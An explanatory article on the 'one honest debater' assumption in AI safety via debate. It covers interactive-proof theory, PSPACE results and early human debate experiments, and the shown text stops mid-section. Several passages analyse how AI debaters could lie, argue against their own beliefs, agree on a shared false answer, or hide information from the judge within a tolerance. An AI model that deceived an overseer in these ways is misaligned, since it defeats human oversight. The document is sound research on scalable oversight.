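# The one-honest-debater assumption in AI safety via debate

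## Debate between AIs, and three meanings of "one honest debater"

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judge decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is part of research on scalable oversight, the search for ways for a weaker overseer to judge the work of a more capable AI system.

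Scalable oversight addresses the difficulty of supervising AI systems on work that is hard to check. Developers can train a system to write code or prove theorems because a program can check the result. For much other work, no such program exists, and human checking is slow and unreliable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and write up only the most surprising one, and even an expert would have trouble judging the finished work directly. In a debate, a second AI system, as capable as the first, would win by finding the flaw, so the expert would not have to find it alone.

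People often say that for this to work, one of the two debaters must be honest. That can mean several different things, some of them much harder to ensure than others.

### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version of debate in five steps.

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
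4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss. Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pick the agent who said the most useful true thing." The judge has no answer key, and the rules don't stop agents from lying. Because human judges are expensive, Irving and colleagues expect to train a separate model to imitate human verdicts and judge most of the debates. They also want the two debaters to be about equally strong, because a much stronger agent could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. The simple way to arrange this is to have one neural network play both sides.

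Debate in this form is a training method. Irving and colleagues say that after training, it is enough to stop after the second step and take the answer, so the user need not see any debate.

### How one argument stands in for many

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent resigns because it sees nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind. The debate should not end earlier just because the judge feels certain. The judge may have been sure of Bali after the second statement, having forgotten about passports, and sure of Alaska after the third, never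 having heard of the expedited service.

The debaters never mention many relevant facts, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasant in summer, or that Hawaii is warm and Americans don't need a passport to go there. The full case for any destination is a tree of all the considerations, the replies to them, and the replies to those replies, and the debate follows a single path down it.

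The path is evidence about the whole tree because at each turn an agent picked the attack it thought most damaging. If Bob had known a worse problem with Alaska than the existence of Bali, he should have raised it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who cannot assess a single move by two professionals can still count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably the stronger player. By the same logic, if Alice had changed her answer after Bob's reply ("Wait, no...Hawaii!"), Bob should have won, since Bali was a good enough reply to her first claim.

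All of this depends on the opponent. Beth Barnes, who had run experiments at OpenAI with people as the debaters, told Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, in 2021 that winning a debate is evidence for the winner's answer only if the losing side played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. She said that someone reading the transcript has to assume the unchallenged statements were correct. If Bob is incompetent or doesn't want to beat Alice, the judge sees one path and learns nothing about the branches Bob did not pursue.

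### Completeness, soundness, equilibrium, oracle

Theorists state the guarantees of debate in terms from the study of interactive proofs, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. In debate, the two debaters are the provers and the judge is the verifier. A strategy is a plan of play that covers anything the opponent might do. The honest strategy defends the correct answer and makes only claims that are honest under the protocol, the debate's set of rules.

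Suppose Alice defends a claim and Bob disputes it. Li and colleagues define two properties that a good protocol should have. Completeness means that if the claim is true, Alice can win by playing honestly, no matter what Bob does. Soundness means that if the claim is false, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by playing honestly, no matter what Alice does.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) defines soundness for a proof system with only one prover as meaning that no cheating prover can convince the verifier of a wrong output, except with small probability. The verifier's own checks provide all the protection. In debate, soundness means that Bob has a winning strategy against a false claim. If he plays something else, the judge may be fooled even though the theorem is still true.

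Completeness and soundness describe the options open to a debater. To ask what Bob will actually do, we need the idea of an equilibrium, which describes the strategies that two debaters who only want to win would settle on. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only its own.

The last term is the oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Theorists use it to represent the parts of a task that no formula captures. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, an AI system drafts a long legal contract. Whether each passage is right depends on human judgment, so the oracle is a human expert whom the verifier can consult about a passage. In the second, an AI system answers questions from a huge dataset such as the web. The oracle is the dataset, and each lookup is a query. In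 both cases, the goal is to reach a reliable verdict with very few queries. A person could check a contract by reading all of it carefully, but couldn't do so for every label a training run needs.

### Three claims under one phrase

With these terms it is possible to pull apart what people mean when they say that debate needs one honest debater.

1. Existence: there is an honest strategy that beats every opponent.
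2. Presence: in the debate at hand, at least one debater plays that strategy.
3. Training: the training process produces a debater that plays it.

Existence is a claim about the rules and the judge. Let $v(s,t)$ be the probability that the judge rules for the true side when the debater defending the truth plays strategy $s$ and its opponent plays $t$. Existence then requires an honest strategy $h$ and a small number $\delta$ such that

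$$v(h,t) \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{for every opposing strategy } t.$$

Completeness and soundness together amount to this inequality, applied once with Alice arguing the true side and once with Bob arguing it. The 2018 theorem about debate and the complexity class PSPACE is a result of this kind for debaters with unlimited computing power. Later results add conditions. For example, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) shows that an honest debater can win with computation comparable to its opponent's if the argument meets certain stability assumptions.

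It also matters whether the honest strategy can vary with the opponent. Li and colleagues contrast their protocol, in which one honest strategy works against all opponents, with prover-estimator debate, in which Bob has a winning strategy against each of Alice's dishonest strategies, but his may depend on hers in complicated ways. They call the second guarantee much weaker, and they expect training to be more stable and tractable when a single strategy wins against everyone. The weaker guarantee that an honest strategy exists therefore also makes it harder to support the claim that training will find one.

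Existence does not guarantee presence, since a chess position can be a forced win for White while the person playing White fails to see it. Presence is also no use without existence, because an honest debater who loses does not help the judge. The first experiment of Irving and colleagues separates the two. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of it, which the programs took turns revealing. The researchers made one program honest and the other a liar that had to name its false digit at the start, so presence held by construction. The honest program won on 88.9 per cent of the images, whereas the judge alone, given six random pixels, identified 59.4 per cent. The liar won on roughly one image in nine, either because no winning honest line of play existed or because the search procedure that chose the moves missed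 it. Whether honesty wins also depends partly on the rules. When the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest program's share fell to 74.4 per cent, with the same pictures, judge and search method.

The 2018 proposal ultimately rests on the training claim, because Irving and colleagues would let the trained system answer without a debate. A second debater can't protect a user who receives only the answer, so the debates during training must already have made truthful answers a habit by rewarding them. Barnes similarly told Filan that a single run of the game gives no particular reason to believe the answers; the hope is that a model trained for a while to win debates ends up giving correct ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, lists four claims that the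 developer must defend. One of them is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium.

### Honesty as a result, honesty as a premise

Irving and colleagues argue that debate is useful if what they call their central claim holds, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They add that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. Their reasoning is that a liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything an opponent may bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Their rules increase that advantage because, unlike in human debating competitions, a debater who has made several arguments loses if the other side refutes any one of them.

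"AI safety via debate" also states three hopes, without proof, about what would follow if its central claim holds. The first is that in every Nash equilibrium of the game, both agents would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could. The second is that some form of self-play, in which a system improves by playing against itself, would find strategies close to such an equilibrium. The third is that the resulting agents would be about as capable as agents trained without safety measures.

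On this picture, nobody has to supply an honest debater, because debaters trained enough to win will be honest. Irving and colleagues stress that the rules don't require either agent to lie or to fool the human. Each agent chooses what to argue for, and both may argue for the same thing. In their experiments, they did assign one player to lie, because people tend to tell the truth anyway, and a test in which both human players chose freely might show nothing about incentives. If an honest player beats every liar, that shows honesty is the best strategy.

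Two 2026 papers by cryptographers and complexity theorists describe the same proposal differently. In July, Chen and colleagues listed three things debate requires of the two AI models: the right incentives to debate, equal computational abilities, and the truthfulness of one of them. They found the truthfulness requirement particularly worrying and traced it to the central claim of the 2018 proposal, which they read as saying that one of the models has an incentive to be truthful. In October, Guan and colleagues called it a "strong assumption" that one prover is sure to argue for the correct answer. They compared this to giving the verifier a powerful AI model on its own side, and wrote that scalable oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model deserves such trust. Both groups then constructed proof systems in which no prover has to be honest.

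The two camps agree on the mathematics but disagree about which of the three claims to take as given. The theorems of debate prove existence. Irving and colleagues expect the incentives in training to produce presence as well. Chen, Guan and their co-authors explicitly assume presence, because the guarantee does not hold for a debate in which neither prover plays the winning strategy. Their account of the formal guarantee is correct, since an incentive to be truthful is a reason to expect truthful play but does not ensure it.

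Chen and colleagues' wording still implies a stronger assumption than debate needs. "Truthful" and "on the verifier's side" suggest an agent of good character, but no proof about debate uses character. They also describe provers who begin with opposing claims. On a yes-or-no question, one of these provers must be defending the true answer, whatever its motives, so the only remaining assumption is that it argues well enough to win. The more serious gap is that the 2018 rules do not guarantee opposing claims.

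Part of the confusion comes from the word "honest", which experimenters have used for the debater they told to defend the answer marked correct. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) objects that a model assigned to the true answer need not believe it. The study recorded what models believed about subjective questions before the debates. The models tended to choose positions that matched the judge's persona over their own prior beliefs, though they were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. These results do not show whether truth wins, since subjective questions have no answer key, but they do show that a debater can argue for a position it does not believe. The theory of debate concerns only how a debater plays.

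### Who is honest, and what the judge can learn

Irving and colleagues want both debaters to be honest. If both know the answer, they agree on it at the start and the judge receives the truth, though their agreement alone doesn't prove that the answer is true. If the question is too hard for them, the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. For example, Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank, and Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. Irving and colleagues think this requires a balance, because debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know the answer.

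Even when both debaters are accurate and the verdict is correct, a debater can leave the judge with an impression of its choosing about some matter outside the question. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a protocol in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities and the judge overrules a report only if it misses by more than a set tolerance. Within that tolerance, the debater can make small adjustments to its reports that carry information about the other matter, and still win. Each report conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The three claims about honest play concern the verdict, so they do not rule this out.

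When exactly one debater is honest, the reliability of the verdict depends on whether there is an honest strategy that wins against every opponent. If there is, the judge's verdict is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the judge does not have to know in advance which debater to trust. If there isn't, a capable liar can leave the judge more confident of the wrong answer than before the debate.

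Now suppose that neither debater cares about the truth, but they disagree, and the question has only two possible answers. One of them is then defending the correct answer, for selfish reasons. Let this debater play $s$ and its opponent play $t$, and suppose the pair is an equilibrium. The debater could always switch to the honest strategy $h$, which would win with probability at least $1-\delta$. At equilibrium no switch improves its chances, so

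$$v(s,t) \ge v(h,t) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The judge's verdict is as reliable as if an honest debater had been present. If the selfish debater falls short of its best possible reply by $\eta$, the bound on the judge's accuracy drops to $1-\delta-\eta$. The holiday example also works with selfish debaters. Alice can mention the passport without caring whether the traveller gets stuck at the border, and Bob corrects her because he would lose if her point went unanswered.

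The demand for a truthful debater is therefore too strong. A competent opponent who wants to win can take the place of an honest debater, provided that an honest strategy would win and that the opponent plays about as well as a debater using that strategy would. In this case the judge can rely on the verdict but should trust the individual statements less. The inequality doesn't restrict how $s$ wins, and a selfish debater will use a false objection if it persuades better than a true one. Irving and colleagues also point out that when only winning counts, a debater who is behind has a reason to gamble, possibly by making a misleading statement.

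The result is even weaker for questions with many possible answers. If the best destination is Hawaii, but Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, both debaters are wrong. The judge learns from a well-played debate only that Bali is better than Alaska. To learn which destination is best, the judge would need a debater with the skill to see that Hawaii beats both and the chance to say so in its opening answer.

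Finally, both debaters may give the same wrong answer. Neither then has a reason to expose the error, because doing so would discredit its own answer. The judge, who has to treat unchallenged statements as correct, accepts the wrong answer. The transcript looks just like one from two honest debaters who agree on the truth.

Zero-sum scoring is meant to make it unstable for both debaters to give the same false answer. Their win probabilities add up to one, so at least one of them wins no more than half the time. That debater could raise its chances to $1-\delta$ by giving the true answer, if it knows that answer and if an honest strategy would win. Either condition can fail. Irving and colleagues, and later Barnes, favour using two copies of one network because they are evenly matched, but the copies are also likely to share mistakes, and neither will point out an error that both make.

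The other failure can occur even when the agents know the right answer. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026), a short theoretical preprint, models such agents, each of whom wants above all for the judge to pick its answer. They name their answers in turn, each hearing the ones before. If they all agree, there is no debate and the judge must accept the answer. If they disagree, each presents evidence for its own answer over many rounds, and the judge adds up the evidence without allowing for the agents having selected it. Suppose there are two agents and two possible answers, and each piece of evidence for the truth weighs slightly more than a piece for the falsehood. If the first agent gave the false answer, it would lose to a truthful second agent, so it tells the truth. The second agent agrees because it would lose by contradicting the first. This happens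 even if both would mildly prefer the human to be wrong. If evidence for the truth instead weighs slightly less, the first agent gives the false answer to avoid losing and the second agrees, even if both would mildly prefer the human to be right.

Sornwanee's judge simply adds up the arguments, so the model is weak evidence about human judges. It is useful because it isolates the central claim of "AI safety via debate" (2018). The agents do not conspire, and apart from a mild preference about the human, they compete for a fixed prize. With two agents, the outcome depends only on whether truth or falsehood is slightly easier to argue for. With three, this no longer matters, because the larger camp wins whichever answer it backs, and the agents' mild preference about the human decides which answer they all give.

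Debaters who disagree about the main answer can still agree on a false supporting claim. Suppose Bob says that an expedited passport takes two weeks, when it actually takes six. If Alice believes him or has a better attack elsewhere, she won't challenge him, and the judge will believe the claim.

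## Why one honest debater is enough in theory: debate and PSPACE

Of the three claims about honest play, mathematics can settle only existence. Irving and colleagues proved it in 2018 for an idealised debate in which the debaters have unlimited computing power and a computer program replaces the human judge. They showed that for a very large class of yes-or-no questions, there is a judging program under which the debater defending the true answer has a strategy that beats every opponent. The verdict is then correct as long as that one debater uses the strategy.

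### From a lone judge to a long debate

The judge $H$ is a program that reads the question $q$ and whatever the debaters have written, then outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. It must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough line between feasible and infeasible computation.

With no debaters, the judge computes $H(q)$ alone. The questions it can answer this way, such as whether a given number is prime, form the class P.

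Alice now joins the judge and wants the judge to say yes. Suppose the question is whether a route shorter than 5,000 kilometres passes through 200 given towns. Finding such a route may be infeasible, but if Alice writes one down, the judge only has to add up the distances. The answer is yes exactly when some $x$ passes the check, written $\exists x\, H(q,x)$. Questions of this form make up the class NP. The judge doesn't need to trust Alice, because if no short route exists, nothing she writes will pass.

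Other questions seem to have no such certificate. A programmer might ask whether any program shorter than the one in use gives the same output on every input. Alice can write a shorter program $x$, but the judge can't try it on every input. Bob, who wants the judge to say no, can name an input $y$ on which the two programs differ, and the judge can run both on that one input (assuming that both run quickly). The answer is yes exactly when

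$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y).$$

Alice's move corresponds to "there exists", since she needs only one good program, and Bob's corresponds to "for all", since her program has to work on every input he could name. If the answer is yes, Alice can name a shorter program that works on every input. If the answer is no, every shorter program fails on some input, and Bob can name that input.

This second step makes the judge depend on a capable opponent. A short route is proof no matter who supplies it, but a shorter program is not, because it may give different outputs from the longer one on some inputs. If Bob names an input on which the two programs happen to agree, Alice wins even though her program may be wrong, and the judge can't tell.

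Bob's objection might also be too complicated for the judge to assess, in which case Alice needs a reply, Bob needs a reply to that, and so on. Each extra statement adds a quantifier:

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)$$

Irving and colleagues match the resulting classes, in order, to supervised learning, reinforcement learning and debate. Supervised learning imitates answers that people can already give, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs that people can recognise as good.

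| Statements | Formula | Class | Kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $H(q)$ | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | $\exists x\,H(q,x)$ | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | $\exists x\,\forall y\,H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P | two-round games |
| a fixed number $n$ | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\cdots H(q,x_0,\ldots)$ | $\Sigma_n$P | $n$-round games |
| polynomially many | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\cdots H(q,x_0,\ldots)$ | PSPACE | games of variable length |

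Debates with a fixed number of statements correspond to the levels of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debates correspond to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The formula also shows why one of the debaters must have a winning strategy. If it is false that Alice has an opening that works against every reply, then for every opening there is a reply that defeats it:

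$$\neg\,\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\cdots\,[H=1] \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \forall x_0\,\exists x_1\cdots\,[H=0].$$

So either Alice can force a yes or Bob can force a no. This holds for any judging program, even one that lets the liar force a win. By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a judging program that lets the debater defending the correct answer force a win. Completeness and soundness then both hold with no chance of error, so $\delta = 0$ in the inequality $v(h,t)\ge 1-\delta$.

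### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with a debate about how many primes there are up to some number. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven, and the judge can test whether a single number is prime but can't count all the primes.

Alice must say how many of her seven claimed primes lie in each half of the range. The lower half, 1 to 8, contains four primes, and the upper half contains two. Her two figures must add up to seven, so they can't both be right. If she says four and three, Bob challenges the upper half, and Alice must divide that claim in the same way.

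| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count | How Alice divides her claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |
| 15 alone | prime | not prime | |

After four divisions, Alice has committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5 and rules for Bob.

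Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere. Had she claimed five and two, Bob would have challenged the lower half, and she would have ended up calling 1, 4, 6 or 8 prime. Had she claimed three and four, both halves would have been false and Bob could have attacked either one. To see that no division can save her, let $e(I)$ be the difference between Alice's count for a range $I$ and the true count. If $I$ splits into halves $L$ and $R$, then

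$$e(I)=e(L)+e(R).$$

The error in a claimed total is the sum of the errors in its two halves, so if the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too. Bob can keep choosing a wrong half until the dispute concerns a single number.

If Alice says six and divides it correctly, Bob has no false count to attack. He can still object to the upper half, then to 13–16, then to 15–16, but Alice gives the true counts each time. The debate ends with her saying that 15 is not prime, which the judge confirms, so her best opening is the true answer.

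The saving grows quickly with the size of the problem. There are about $10^{30}$ candidate numbers of up to 100 binary digits, and the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take on the order of $10^{15}$ steps. The debate takes 100 rounds, and the judge adds or subtracts in each round and tests one number at the end.

### The general proof

The same halving works for any computation with limited memory. A machine with $s$ bits of memory can be in at most $2^s$ different states. If it returns to an earlier state, it will loop forever, so a run that finishes must do so within $2^s$ steps. Alice claims that the machine, started on the question, ends in a state that means yes. She writes down the full contents of its memory at the halfway point, which splits her claim into two parts, that the machine gets from the start to the halfway state and that it gets from there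 to the end. If the whole claim is false, at least one part is false, and Bob picks a false one. After $s$ rounds of this, the two sides disagree about a single step, which the judge can run. Alice writes $s$ bits per round, so the transcript is about $s^2$ bits long. For a machine with 1,000 bits of memory, a debate of 1,000 rounds can settle the result of a run of up to $2^{1000}$ steps.

Debates of polynomial length can't solve problems outside PSPACE either. A computer could work out which side has a forced win by checking the possible debates one at a time, keeping in memory only the current debate and a few notes about which branches it has settled. This might take exponential time but only polynomial memory.

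Irving and colleagues' proof is two lines long because it relies on a standard textbook theorem that every PSPACE problem can be expressed as an alternating formula of the right kind. PSPACE also includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns, and the simulation of a physical process over exponentially many steps if its state has a short description.

The proof relies on several conditions that a real debate may not meet.

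- The debaters have unlimited computing power. To report the halfway state of a run of $2^{1000}$ steps, Alice must know it.
- The judge makes no mistake on the last step. If the judge thinks that 15 is prime, Alice wins with a false total, and Bob's four correct choices have achieved nothing.
- The computation is deterministic. Irving and colleagues note that their protocol for simulations fails otherwise. A process with random steps has no single halfway state for Alice to report.
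- Alice's claims are on record before Bob chooses. If she could wait until he picked the upper half and then say that it holds two primes after all, and that the seventh was in the lower half, he would never catch her.
- The honest player can find the winning move. Unlimited computing power takes care of this in the theorem, because a debater could search every possible continuation. A real debater may know that a total is false and be unable to tell which half is false.

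Bob's part in the prime debate shows how demanding the last condition is. To choose between the halves, he has to know the true number of primes in at least one of them, and finding that is nearly as hard as answering the original question. Comparing two figures that both look false doesn't help him. The theorem leaves the debaters' work out of account because it measures only the judge's.

Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that such systems could be limited by the models and their training rather than by the judge's feedback. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, gives a similar reason for using this kind of mathematics: it can show when an oversight method has good equilibria, when it is impossible, and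 how large its errors can be. The agenda also describes every debate protocol so far, including the original, as insufficient in some way.

### Older games with a referee

The theorem applies an older idea, the alternating Turing machine, which Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer introduced in work published in full as *Alternation* (1981). This imaginary computer accepts from an existential state if at least one next step leads to acceptance, and from a universal state if every next step does. Lecture slides in University of Oxford's *Computational Complexity* (2022) present the corresponding formula as a game in which one player wants it to be true and the other wants it to be false. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved that the time an alternating machine needs matches the memory an ordinary machine needs, up to squaring. The $s^2$ bits in the debate about a machine's memory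 are an instance of that squaring.

Complexity theorists used the word "debate" long before 2018. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor characterised PSPACE through debates between two players before a verifier that reads only part of the transcript. Russell and Sundaram (1993) built on this work in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*. In a 1997 conference paper, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied competing provers before a weak referee.

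Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum turned the idea into a practical tool in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client with a weak computer sends the same program to several rented servers. If all the servers return the same output, the client accepts it. If two disagree, the client can settle the dispute by narrowing it to a single step of the program and running that step itself.

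One honest server is enough, however many dishonest ones there are. Suppose there are five servers and four of them cheat. Whenever two of the remaining servers disagree, the client makes them play the game and drops the loser. The honest server never loses, because it can defend every step it reports, so each game removes a cheat. After at most four games, the remaining servers, including the honest one, all give the same answer. If the client took a majority vote instead, the cheats could win by coordinating.

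Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and ran it on live cloud servers. They reported that it was efficient for both the client and the servers. Their setting meets nearly all the conditions that are doubtful for AI debate. The client has the program, each step has one correct result, and the honest server can win by running the program as asked. The client still has to assume that at least one server is honest. This assumption is more plausible for servers rented from competing companies than for two copies of one neural network.

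### Why a single prover can sometimes replace the debate

A judge who only needed to check PSPACE claims could do without a second debater. The theorem IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs, states that a polynomial-time verifier can check any PSPACE claim by questioning one powerful, untrusted prover. The verifier's questions depend on random choices, and a lying prover fails with high probability.

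It is not obvious how this could work. Bob was useful in the prime debate because he knew which half to pick each time. Suppose he leaves, and the judge picks by tossing a coin. The judge then catches Alice's false claim about 15 only if all four tosses go the right way, so she escapes 15 times out of 16. With 100-digit binary numbers, the judge's chance of catching a single false entry is about 1 in $10^{30}$.

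The proof of IP = PSPACE makes random questions effective by translating logic into algebra. A small example shows the method. The statement "$x$ or $y$" is true for three of the four ways of setting $x$ and $y$ to 0 or 1. The polynomial

$$p(x,y)=x+y-xy$$

gives the same answers at those four points, so adding up its values there gives 3. Suppose that a lying prover claims 4. The verifier asks for the sum over $y$ as a function of $x$. The true function is $g(x)=p(x,0)+p(x,1)=x+1$, and $g(0)+g(1)=3$. The liar needs a function whose two values add up to 4, and might send $g^*(x)=2x+1$.

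The verifier now picks a random number from the 101 available in arithmetic modulo 101, not just 0 or 1. Suppose it picks 5. The liar's function gives 11, so the liar is committed to $p(5,0)+p(5,1)=11$. The verifier works out the two terms, 5 and 1, and gets 6, which exposes the lie. The true function $x+1$ and the liar's function $2x+1$ agree only at $x=0$, so the liar would have escaped with probability 1 in 101. With more variables, the verifier repeats the step for each one, and the proof for all of PSPACE needs further techniques to keep the polynomials simple. In both cases, a false polynomial differs from the true one almost everywhere, so the verifier can find the error without anyone pointing to it.

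The verifier can do this only if it can see how the formula is built, because it has to replace logical operations such as "or" with polynomials. The expression "5 or $y$" is undefined in logic, and it gets a value only from the polynomial that replaces "or".

### Black-box judgment and the return of the second debater

When a task involves human judgment, there may be no formula to inspect. For example, nobody can write a lawyer's opinion of a contract as a polynomial or ask the lawyer about a point halfway between two passages. The lawyer acts as an oracle, written $O$, that all parties can consult. A result relativises if it holds no matter which oracle all parties can consult.

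IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Russell and Sundaram recount that earlier researchers had shown that the two classes differ with probability 1 relative to a random oracle, which answers each possible question by an independent coin toss. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras write in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main theorems about the power of interactive proofs "are actually false" once computations can consult a black box, so the difficulty is not just that one method of proof fails.

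Suppose a single AI system claims that all 1,000 passages of a contract are acceptable, when one is not. If the verifier asks a lawyer to check ten passages at random, the chance of finding the bad one is 1 in 100. The system won't point it out, and no algebra connects the bad passage to the others. A second debater who knows which passage is bad and wants the claim to fail can point to it, so the verifier needs to ask the lawyer about only that passage.

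Debate relativises because its proof treats the judge as a black box. If $H$ in the alternating formula is replaced with a judge who may consult the oracle $O$, the formula still describes a game in which one side can force a win. The halving argument also still works, because if the last disputed step is a question to the oracle, the judge can ask the oracle. Russell and Sundaram had already stated in 1993 that, relative to every oracle, polynomially long debates before a deterministic verifier decide exactly PSPACE.

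Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute concluded in 2025 that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize," as quoted by Chen and colleagues. They reason that a human overseer resembles an oracle, because we can question people and read their answers but can't write people down as a circuit and evaluate it at unfamiliar points. They offer this as a heuristic and allow for exceptions, such as tasks where a formal program does the checking. They also regard relativising as necessary but not sufficient, since a theorem can account for the limits of human judgment and still assume too much about what the machines can work out.

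Charles Bennett and John Gill proposed in 1981 that relations between complexity classes which hold for a random oracle also hold without one, but IP = PSPACE is a counterexample. It doesn't undermine Irving and Marshall's argument, because they use oracles to describe a task that includes a black box, not to predict facts about ordinary computation. It matters more that human judgment isn't random, because a proof might be able to exploit some of the structure in people's answers. Chen and colleagues pursue this possibility by assuming particular kinds of oracle or computation, since a single-prover system can't cover them all.

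The classical checks on a single prover require access to the inner workings of the task. Debate accepts the one-honest-debater assumption to avoid this requirement. The judge can treat the task as a black box and rely on the opponent to find the error.

### How little the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge may still have to read a long transcript. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of it the judge needs. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must read to decide correctly. For a question $n$ bits long, they found that a number proportional to $\log n$ is enough for everything that efficient debate can decide. (Logarithms here are to base 2. Strictly, the result concerns PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE in which the machine also gets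 a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on the question's length.)

Their proof has the debaters argue about the verdict too. Start with any debate whose judge is a feasible program, and write that program as a circuit of $m$ simple gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. After the ordinary debate ends, Alice writes down the output of every gate as the judge's program runs on the transcript. Bob points to one gate. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes $\log m$ bits, and then reads the output that Alice wrote for that gate and the two inputs. If the output doesn't follow from the inputs, Bob wins. The total is at most

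$$\log m + 3.$$

If the program would have ruled for Alice, she can fill in every gate correctly, and Bob has no error to point to. If it would have ruled for Bob, either Alice's record shows a verdict for him or at least one gate is wrong. This is the same argument as in the prime-counting example, with gates in place of numbers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that the judge can't manage with many fewer bits. Each bit the judge reads can send it to one of two places next, so a judge that reads $\ell$ bits has at most $2^\ell$ places it could look. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, so $\ell$ must be at least $\log n$. Letting the judge toss coins saves at most about three bits. The judges of Condon and her co-authors needed only a constant number of bits from the transcript, but they could also read the whole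 question without adding to that number, so the two results count different things.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for an input of a million bits, the judge needs only around 20 queries, whatever the complexity of the problem. That figure is $\log n$ and leaves out the size of the judging program. The bound is 43 if the program has $n^2$ gates and 63 if it has $n^3$, both still far smaller than a million.

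They should not be read as 43 questions to a human expert, because the proof is for judges that are ordinary circuits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the resources needed to consult human values as an open problem. Russell and Sundaram's paper gives a reason for caution. It shows that with a random oracle, no fixed polynomial allowance of transcript bits is enough for all of PSPACE. If the judge may read $n^k$ bits, they can direct it to at most about $2^{n^k}$ different questions for the oracle, and the one that matters may be among $2^{n^{2k}}$. In the contract example, a lawyer who rules on a disputed passage has to read the passage, however short Bob's pointer to it is.

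The debaters in this result also have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a logarithmic number of queries would still suffice without it. Bob needs that power during the ordinary debate, when he has to know which half of Alice's claim is false. He doesn't need it in the last stage, because he can find a wrong gate by running the judge's program himself.

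## Arguments whose flaw the honest debater cannot find

The PSPACE theorem assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power. Without it, he may be unable to tell which part of Alice's false claim to attack. A team at OpenAI encountered this problem in 2019 and 2020, when it had people debate physics questions. By then the team had fixed a series of simpler problems with the rules, but found no fix for this one.

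### Debating physics in front of laypeople

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the debates held in late 2019. Two people who understood the physics argued in front of a judge who did not. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation. One puzzle is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after spending at most ten minutes with the debate.

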